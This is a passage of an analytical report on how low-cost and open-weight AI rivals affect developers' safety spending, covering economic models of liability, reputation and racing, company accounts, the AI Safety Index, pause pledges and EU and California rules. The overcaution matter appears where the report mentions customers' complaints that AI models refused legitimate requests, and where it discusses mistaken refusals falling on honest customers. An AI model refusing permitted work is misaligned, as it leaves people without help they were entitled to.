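Their formulas show why, assuming an even split of revenue. Without the rule, each company contributes 0.25 and earns a profit of 0.1875. With it, the developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49, so it contributes nothing and its profit rises to 0.245. The deployer makes the entire contribution and earns only about 0.005. Rules on both companies work much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety is twice what it would be without a rule, and each company's profit rises to 0.25.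 Both would have liked to promise this much without a rule, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise.

Tsoy attributes the different results to the simpler costs in this game and to its lack of competing deployers. The deployers also behave differently. In Tsoy's model, they always top up safety to a target. In Laufer and colleagues' game, an unregulated deployer adds a fixed amount to whatever the developer supplies, so a developer that cuts its own work gets a less safe product and less revenue. The rule makes the deployer top up to a target instead, and the developer takes advantage of this by doing less. Lindy's tuning of its DeepSeek set-up looks more like topping up to a target, though the target was quality rather than safety.

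Tsoy finds that dividing existing legal liability between developer and deployer changes only the fee, because the developer charges more to cover its share. New liability usually raises investment, but it can lower it if training cannot prevent most of the accidents, because the liability then mainly reduces the profits that pay for safety.

Open weights weaken the first of these results. A deployer that downloads a free model pays no fee, so the developer cannot pass on its share of the liability. Whom the law holds responsible then matters again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to AI: when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in preventing it. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided liability among the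 companies that build and use AI agents.

### Newcomers that face lighter demands

Tsoy assumes the free model already exists and doesn't model the decision to build it. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Safety vs. Performance* that a newcomer can catch up with an established developer that has far more data because the newcomer can get away with being less safe. They assume that established companies attract more attention from regulators and the public, and so suffer more reputational damage when a model misbehaves.

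In one economic model, each company divides its training data between examples that teach performance and examples that teach safety. The two aims partly conflict, so safety training lowers the established company's performance by an amount that more data cannot recover. A newcomer facing weaker safety demands can therefore match that performance with a finite amount of data, even if the established company has an infinite amount. When the established company has a moderately large but finite supply, a scaling rate estimated from real language models implies that a 16-fold increase in its data raises the amount the newcomer needs only about 8-fold.

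Tighter safety demands on newcomers have the opposite effect. Halving the performance advantage that a newcomer gets from laxer safety multiplies the data it needs by about 8 at first and by about 15 when the advantage is already small. A regulator that wants more competition may therefore be tempted to demand less safety from newcomers, which Jagadeesan and colleagues warn leads to "a race to the bottom for safety".

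The newcomer's advantage depends on how much safety and performance conflict. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that it shrinks as the two become more compatible. Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never makes a model less useful, which would eliminate the advantage. The extent of the conflict probably varies by task. Refusing to discuss dangerous chemistry makes a model less useful to some honest chemists, while training it not to invent refund policies makes it both safer and more useful.

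An established developer can also respond by changing how much it discloses. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer whose disclosures help deployers adapt its model but also make a rival's model easier to use. As future business becomes more valuable, the developer may at first disclose less, to limit the rival's advantage. The paper's analysis leaves out safety. But deployers need some of the same information to test a model and train it further, so a developer that disclosed less could make their safety work more expensive.

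### When outside safety work replaces a company's own

If developers' safety budgets shrink, governments and charities might try to fill the gap, but some of their money could replace the companies' own. A profit-seeking developer spends on safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on making the model more capable. If a charity does some of the same safety work for free, the developer's next dollar of safety spending earns less, so the developer moves money elsewhere, perhaps into capability.

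Tsoy's formulas give a sense of how large this effect could be. Suppose a charity gives every deployer free training examples that add 25 to its safety level. With ten deployers, each cuts its spending from 75 to 50 and the level stays at 100, so the gift saves the companies money without improving safety. With 200 deployers, the developer cuts its spending from 2,924 to about 2,390, and the level rises from 171 to about 180 because about two-thirds of the gift replaces the developer's own work.

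Outside work can also affect whether a company releases a model at all. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that developers accept more risk than is good for society, but only up to a limit. Research that brings a model's risk just below this limit could lead a company to release it even though it is still very harmful on average. Similarly, work that prevents small, visible accidents may reduce the public alarm that would have led companies and governments to do more.

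These arguments apply most strongly to work that companies would otherwise pay for. A developer has little commercial reason to fund research on catastrophic risks that no customer asks about, so outside funding would displace little there. The form of the help also matters. If the charity instead gave deployers a tool that halved the cost of collecting their own examples, the ten in the example would raise their target from 100 to about 141. With 200 deployers, the developer does all the work, so the tool would help only if it cut the developer's costs. Halving those costs would raise the level from 171 to about 215.

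## Economic models of reputation and racing

In Tsoy's economic model, cheap rivals don't change how much a developer spends on safety until the developer can no longer cover its costs, partly because deployers can see how safe its AI is before they pay. If they couldn't, the developer would need another reason not to skimp on safety. The usual reason is fear of losing customers who find out that it skimped, and that fear weakens as cheap rivals reduce the profit those customers bring. A developer with a competitor close behind may also test its models less before releasing them, to save time rather than money.

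### Why a good reputation needs a profit margin

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep sellers honest if no court enforced their promises. They assumed that a cheated customer tells all the others, and nobody trusts that seller's promises again. Sellers still cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product. An honest seller then earns no profit, so it loses nothing if its customers leave, and it can make a quick gain by selling a poor product at the good product's price. Buyers foresee this and won't pay for any quality they can't check. To get that quality, they have to pay a premium above the cost of production, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

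Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large this premium must be. Suppose a developer's safety work costs s per customer each year, the interest rate is r, and the developer earns a premium of m above all its costs, including safety. If it keeps doing the work, it earns m this year and every later year, which is worth m + m/r today. If it stops, it earns m + s this year and then loses the customer. Honesty pays when

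m/r ≥ s

If skipping safety work saves a developer $1 and the interest rate is 10%, the premium must be at least $0.10 a year for the developer to keep doing the work. A developer that earns a premium of $0.30 could lose two-thirds of it to cheap rivals without changing its safety work. If the premium fell to $0.09, the developer would stop the work altogether, even though it was still making a profit.

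The premium has to be larger if buyers are slow to notice faults. Shapiro's earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives safety features as an example of something hard to judge even after purchase. If buyers take n years to notice a fault, the developer saves money in each of those years, and the premium must be at least s × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1). If buyers instead have a fixed chance of noticing each year, the premium must be at least s × r divided by that chance.

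| When buyers notice the missing safety work | Premium needed for each $1 saved |
|---|---|
| After one year | $0.10 |
| After three years | $0.33 |
| After ten years | $1.59 |
| 10% chance each year | $1.00 |
| 1% chance each year | $10.00 |

If a chatbot invents refund policies, a customer will probably notice within weeks, so a small price premium may be enough to motivate the developer to prevent it. Customers might never notice if a developer neglects work on catastrophic risks, so no plausible premium would protect that work.

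Competition also affects how long a developer can expect to keep its customers. If half of them leave for cheaper models every year however well it behaves, then by the same reasoning the required premium rises from $0.10 to $1.20. Klein and Leffler point out that growth lowers the premium. A developer whose business grows 5% a year needs only about $0.05. Low prices have brought both more switching and more growth, so the net effect could be to raise or lower the required premium.

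A company also has more reason to stay honest when it has invested money it can't recover by leaving the business. Klein and Leffler describe such investments as a hostage, because the company loses them if its customers leave. A developer that has spent $1bn on training needs customers to earn that money back, so it may have a lot to lose even if it makes no profit overall. A host that rents out general-purpose chips has less to lose, because it can use them for something else. Cheap rivals may therefore have to reduce a frontier developer's earnings quite far before it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation.

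A legal minimum for safety makes reputation work better in Shapiro's analysis. If the law already requires half of the safety work, cutting the rest saves only $0.50, and a premium of $0.05 is enough to deter that. Even a modest rule helps here, unlike in the game Laufer and colleagues studied, but somebody has to be able to check that companies obey it. The rule also removes cheap products that some buyers would have preferred.

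### When buyers can't tell careful sellers from careless ones

Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* how bad products can drive out good ones. The owner of a used car knows whether it is any good, but the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

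Suppose that deployers would pay $1.50 extra for a well-tested AI model and that the testing costs $1. If they believe that 75% of the models on sale are well tested but can't tell which, they will pay about $1.12 extra for any model, so testing is profitable. If cheap untested models lower that share to 60%, deployers will pay only $0.90 extra. Developers who test their models then lose money on testing and stop, even though deployers would have paid enough to cover it if they could see which models were tested.

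Klein and Leffler note that when buyers can't identify who made a product, the whole industry shares the damage from a bad one, so each company has less reason to avoid making one. This is less of a problem for developers like Anthropic and DeepSeek, which sell under their own names and so have their own reputations. It may be more serious for hosts of open-weight models. Škvorc found that the same model scored differently on different hosts, and a user of Lindy's assistant has little reason to know which host it runs on.

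In Klein and Leffler's basic account, a seller can't take customers from an honest competitor by charging less, because buyers know what good quality costs and treat a lower price as a sign of cheating. This account is hard to apply to AI, where better design explains much of the fall in prices. A low price is therefore weak evidence that a developer has neglected safety, and buyers can mistake a careless developer for an efficient one.

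However, cheap rivals may make developers compete harder on safety. If buyers can verify safety before they pay, a developer can't cheat and needs no premium to stay honest. A developer that can't match a rival's price might then offer better-tested models instead. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because this work is hard to separate from improving the product. But it also argues that frontier developers neglect research into catastrophic risks.

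Verification can also shift spending towards the safety measures that are easiest to demonstrate. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer under outside pressure will choose measures that satisfy the people applying the pressure, which may not be the measures that reduce risk most. A developer facing low-cost rivals could therefore increase its total safety spending while spending less on dangers its customers never ask about.

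### Racing with a rival close behind

Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Economists have mostly studied a more extreme form of this pressure, in which companies race to be first to build AI powerful enough to transform the economy.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on an early model of an AI race from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the earlier model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much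 a team minds losing.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ. That is worth about s − Δ to it, against (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, so it will overtake if es is greater than Δ. The safest the leader can be without losing is therefore

s = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ/e is larger than that. With a lead of 0.4 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a cheap follower cuts the lead to 0.1, safety also falls to 0.1. But cheap followers may make losing less painful, because a company that comes second can still have a capable model and a business. If e fell to 0.25 at the same time, safety would return to 0.4. The effect of a cheap follower depends on whether it shrinks the lead faster than it shrinks the prize.

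Developers that are behind in a race may be less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players responded to what their opponents did. The race was short, and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. The risk also fell on the player who took it, whereas a real developer can impose much of its risk on others.

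### More racers, or a smaller prize?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies moves some of those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each company expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

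A low-cost developer makes this worse only if it is trying to reach AGI first. One that depends on distillation needs a more advanced developer to copy, so it may take the leaders' revenue without joining their race. The effect of that lost revenue depends on how many companies are racing. When there are few, giving each more resources would reduce the risk, so losing revenue should increase it. When there are many, losing revenue should reduce the risk, because companies would use extra resources mostly to go faster. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so it might fall into the first group, but the model's cutoff depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

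Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low. When it is high enough, constant racing no longer makes sense for either, and they can keep to the pace of safety knowledge without government enforcement. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

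The boundaries depend on how much a company gains from its own progress. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed, and each unit of a company's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. Pacing then becomes possible at a risk rate of 0.5, and constant racing stops being stable above 1. If cheap copying cut the gain from a company's own progress from 2 to 1.5, these boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.75. With the risk rate fixed at 0.9, the companies would move from the middle range, where both pacing and constant racing are possible, to the range where constant racing is unstable.

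The lead also shrinks under pacing. The leader holds back while the follower runs at full speed until it draws level, and then both slow down. Pacing fails if the follower will never slow down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing such a rival gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it holds back and 0.3448 if it races, so it races. A follower that relies on copying the leader would presumably have to slow down when the leader did, because it would run out of things to copy.

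Two side effects could work in the opposite direction. Slower progress in safety knowledge makes racing more likely, so lost revenue could encourage racing if it reduces safety research. Fear of copying may also lead developers to keep new models internal for longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices.

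Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of AI developers' rush comes from competing for a commercial prize. In the model, three developers share the risk of catastrophe as AI advances from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. This advance takes 18 months when they race, but would take 69 under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff. They hurry because later profits are worth less to them, each counts only a third of the risk its speed adds, and arriving early improves each developer's chance of winning the prize.

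In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with racing and about 6% with the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of this gap if this change is made first, but only 39% if each developer already counts all the risk it adds. Averaging the two gives 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe with racing is 25% instead. The scenario is invented, and the prize's large role partly results from how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing into capability research, then chose how strongly the contest rewards speed to produce that share.

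The scenario is more useful for comparing what a cheap follower might do.

| Change to Gan's baseline | Computing used for capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| A fourth developer joins the race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| The prize falls from a half to a quarter of what developers have at stake | 8.4% | 29 | 49% |
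| Every developer publishes its capability findings at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A cheap follower that competes for the prize speeds up the race, while one that only shrinks the prize slows it considerably. Today's open-weight releases are far from the case in the last row, because the leading developers keep their best methods private and can still gain a lead. Gan also leaves customer revenue out of developers' payoffs and fixes safety research at 5% of computing. The results therefore concern the speed of development and provide no direct estimate of how low prices affect safety budgets.

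### Observations that would favour each model

A rival that cut its price without improving its AI would help separate the reputation explanation from the racing one. The leader's profit margin would shrink but its lead would not, so if it then did less safety work, that would favour the reputation account of Klein and Leffler and of Shapiro. A rival that caught up in ability but charged as much as the leader would be a better test of racing. If the leader then shortened its testing or loosened a written safety commitment while its margins held steady, that would support the racing models. DeepSeek-R1 was cheap and close to the frontier, so a reaction to it would fit either explanation.

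The reputation account also predicts that developers will keep the safety work customers can check and first cut the work customers can't, and that the cuts will come suddenly once margins get thin enough. If developers instead expanded independently checked testing as low-cost rivals gained customers, that would support the view that competition improves verifiable safety. If Akerlof's problem applies, careful developers will be unable to charge more for their care until a trusted certificate lets buyers recognize it.

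Armstrong and colleagues' racing model would gain support if safety work shrank as the gap between the top two developers closed, with no change in the number of racers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would gain support if safety work shrank as more companies joined the race, even with the gap unchanged. Gan's emphasis on the prize would gain support if developers raced less hard when a head start became less valuable to customers and investors.

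Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on companies voluntarily slowing down when the danger looks greater. Public statements are weak evidence that they do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival American companies soon voiced support. But Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that companies may favour common rules because these relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals, so a company can sincerely call for slower development while still developing AI as fast as it can.

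## Company accounts and policies: what developers spend on safety

A company's accounts should be better evidence than its chief executive's speeches, because investors can sue if the accounts mislead them. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus disclosed much of the company's finances, but no safety budget has emerged from it. No other developer, leading or low-cost, appears to publish a yearly total for safety spending either. Judging whether safety's share of spending is rising or falling therefore requires indirect evidence, such as staff counts, published research, outside grades and written policies.

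### Anthropic's accounts

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said before the listing that frontier companies "are just going to need access to capital" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). They need it partly for research. Buntz's magazine, *Research & Development World*, put Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74bn for the first half of 2026, more than the ongoing research spending of Merck or Eli Lilly. This was about 60% of Anthropic's revenue of $16.3bn in those six months (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Each 1% of the research budget spent on safety would have been $97m.

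The $9.74bn covers research on making models more capable as well as research on making them safer. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research expense, but not the part spent on safety. Some safety spending also falls outside research. The cost of running a filter on every customer's request would normally count as a cost of serving customers, and the salaries of lawyers and policy staff as general expenses.

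Even a company that wanted to publish a safety figure would have to decide, somewhat arbitrarily, what to count. Suppose a training run costs $100m and a fifth of its examples teach the model what to refuse. The company could count $20m as safety spending. It could also count the whole $100m, because the model would be unfit to release without the run, or nothing, because it would have paid for the run anyway. Two developers doing identical work could therefore report very different shares of spending on safety.

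Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a consortium of organisations early access to Claude Mythos, a powerful model it had held back from general release. It committed up to $100m in usage credits and $4m in donations to groups that secure open-source software. The credits are valued at Anthropic's own prices, which Buntz lists as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If running the model cost a fifth of those prices (an invented figure), the credits would cost Anthropic at most $20m. The $4m in cash is about 0.04% of the research budget for half a year.

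Anthropic's accounts suggest that cheap rivals have not left it with less to spend. Its revenue was $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total. Matt Rogers, who runs the home-appliance company Mill, told Axios in June 2026 that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Some customers are moving work elsewhere, as Lindy did, but the rest have increased their spending by far more than Anthropic has lost.

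Rijo's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss. Anthropic attributes the $567m loss mainly to $5.0bn of computing that it rented at short notice and $2.0bn of non-cash charges for matching donations. Neither has much to do with cheap competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company still had $131bn of the $141bn it had raised. If Anthropic cut its safety work in 2026, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason.

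If Anthropic had kept its safety budget constant in dollars between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue growth would have reduced safety spending as a share of revenue by 92%.

### What Anthropic tells investors about rivals and safety

*Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026) lists collapsing prices, rising bills and rivals that are catching up among the threats to the company. But the strategy in Anthropic's prospectus is mostly aimed at rivals near the frontier. Mowshowitz reads it as a plan to build AI that speeds up the development of better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A company with this plan would respond to cheap models mainly by trying to move further ahead of them, which takes money and computing power that safety teams also want.

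Anthropic presents safety to investors mainly as part of its purpose. It states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal status gives its directors some protection if they spend more on safety than would maximise profit, but it does not set a minimum for that spending.

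Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety, to look like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else. Anthropic does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But lawyers write risk warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so a long or frightening warning doesn't show how much the company spends on safety.

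Whether safety helps to sell models depends on what customers notice. In September 2026 Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models after customers had complained about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests. It advertised 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI faced much the same market but moved in the opposite direction, warning customers that the safeguards on its new Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic may have made its safeguards more accurate or loosened them, since either change would reduce the number of interventions. Determining which would require knowing how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change.

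### Other developers' figures

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07bn in 2025 and costs of $34bn, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes these figures from press reports of OpenAI's audited statement, and they don't show how much went to safety. Because OpenAI spent far more than it earned, its investors' willingness to fund its losses limited its safety budget that year more than its customers' payments did.

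Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are parts of much larger companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending about $49bn on research and development in 2024, and Meta about $44bn, but this includes work on products such as phones and virtual-reality headsets. Amazon reports its technology and infrastructure costs as a single figure, which was $88.5bn in 2024. Alibaba's research total covers its shops and cloud business as well as its Qwen models.

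Among the low-cost developers, Z.ai has disclosed the most because it has sold shares in Hong Kong. Its listing documents report research spending of about 2.2bn yuan ($300m) in 2024, seven times its revenue. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are private companies and publish no comparable accounts. Z.ai's figures show that measuring safety spending as a share of revenue can be misleading for a young company. If Z.ai had spent 2% of its research budget on safety, that would have been 14% of its revenue, several times the share that a mature company with a much larger safety team might report.

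Companies can count safety spending when they want to. In 2021, under heavy criticism, Facebook (now Meta) announced that it had spent more than $13bn on "safety and security" since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on it. Most of that concerned harmful posts and accounts on its social networks, so the figure doesn't show how much Meta spends on the safety of its AI models. Nobody outside the company could check what the figure included.

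### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made the only well-known promise to devote a fixed share of its resources to safety. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Under that wording, OpenAI promised much less than a fifth of its future computing. Suppose it had 100 units of computing a year in 2023 and tripled the amount each year. The pledge would then provide 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. That is 5% of the computing in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth, a fall of 96% even if OpenAI kept its promise in full.

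People familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it had been promised, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing for its research.

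The episode is good evidence that a safety budget can give way to commercial work, but poor evidence about the effect of cheap rivals, because it ended eight months before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made low-cost Chinese competition a major concern in America. OpenAI's closest competitors in 2023 and early 2024 were Google and Anthropic.

### Staff, papers and test reports

Staff counts give a partial indication of safety budgets, since researchers' pay and the computing they use are large costs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on AI governance at OpenAI, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very powerful AI, and that about 16 remained. His estimate leaves out staff who trained models to refuse harmful requests or watched for misuse, and OpenAI may have hired more of them at the same time. Reviewers for the Future of Life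 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. The index reports two layers of safety work at Alibaba, one by the team that builds Qwen and one by the company's security staff, but gives no headcount for either.

Published research is easier to count. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Such a count includes only what companies are willing to share, so a developer that started keeping its safety methods secret to stop rivals from copying them would appear to have cut its research.

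Test reports show that someone did at least some testing before release. Amazon published a safety framework in February 2025 and later a report on whether its Nova Premier model crossed the framework's danger thresholds. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 has a short section describing how staff attacked the model with harmful requests and compared it with other Chinese models. A few pages may represent a week's work or several months', so these reports are better evidence of which risks a developer considered than of what it spent.

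### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the most systematic comparison of developers. For its July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
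|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The four developers best known for cheap or open-weight models (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) have an average grade of 0.64, compared with 2.07 for the top four in the table. If these grades roughly reflect effort on safety, safety work per unit of AI use falls whenever customers move from the top four to the cheaper developers, even if no developer changes its practices.

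Low prices alone can't explain bad grades, though. xAI tries to compete at the frontier but scores about the same as the low-cost group, and Meta scores twice as high despite having released many open-weight models.

The grades measure a company's practices and, partly, how openly it describes them. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a developer that does good work in private will score badly. Reviewers found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and thought their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer chatbots to the public, so these developers must do some safety work they might not otherwise do, much of it about political and other prohibited content.

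### Clauses about rivals

Developers explain how competitors affect their safety work only in their written policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it then requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

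The argument for such a clause is that safeguards achieve less once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack and OpenAI's safeguards would stop all of them. If 90 can get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards stop only 10, but honest customers still face the same mistaken refusals. The argument against it is that every developer can reason this way. If a second company loosens its safeguards because the first did, a third has more reason to follow, and the remaining 10 people can get help too.

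OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival's model is dangerous enough to count as high-risk, whatever its price. A low-cost developer that trails the leaders could trigger it, especially by releasing open weights. But such developers now usually reach a given ability some months after the leaders, so a leading rival that skimped on safety would probably trigger the clause first.

Anthropic had a similar provision before DeepSeek's rise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to a model's abilities. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The policy's main commitment was still to pause if Anthropic couldn't make its own models safe enough.

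In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases, and turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The newsletter Memorandum describes the change as a "dual condition" under which Anthropic would pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. In both accounts, Anthropic no longer promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

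Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this view, if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and nobody would be safer. Memorandum finds this coherent but points out that every participant in every arms race has reasoned the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, accuses companies of planning to release even demonstrably unsafe systems. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, which its reviewers call "moving goalposts".

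Kaplan's phrase describes other leaders, since a company that copies last year's abilities at a tenth of the price isn't blazing ahead. Anthropic also had plenty of money, having raised $30bn in the same month at a valuation of $380bn. Loosening a written commitment under those conditions fits the racing models better than the reputation models, in which safety work declines because profits shrink.

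Cheap followers could still matter indirectly. Under the dual condition as Memorandum describes it, Anthropic would pause only if it were the leader, so the condition would no longer be met if a follower caught up. Cheap rivals also give the leaders a commercial reason to release new models sooner, because older ones lose their price premium. Neither effect would appear in the companies' stated reasons.

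Anthropic has also said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and it was the only frontier developer that refused to sign a letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Such restrictions might reduce misuse, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheap competition, so it's unclear from the refusal which motive was stronger. Clearer evidence may come soon, because Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its policy for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. If it then delays a release or pays for costly safeguards, that would show that the revised policy still has some force.

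### What the law requires

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes voluntary safety pledges eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. Two laws, one in the European Union and one in California, set a minimum by requiring particular kinds of work, but neither requires developers to spend a particular amount.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any developer that supplies such a model in the EU, even if the developer is based elsewhere. Developers that release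 a model with open weights are exempt from some documentation duties if the model is below the threshold, but not from the duties for models with systemic risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500m in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum fine is $1m per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15m, whichever is higher.

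Many low-cost models fall below both thresholds. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies the parameters that a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, that is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Developers' published figures put several other models from 2025 in the same range.

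| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated calculations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 32bn | 15.5tn | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
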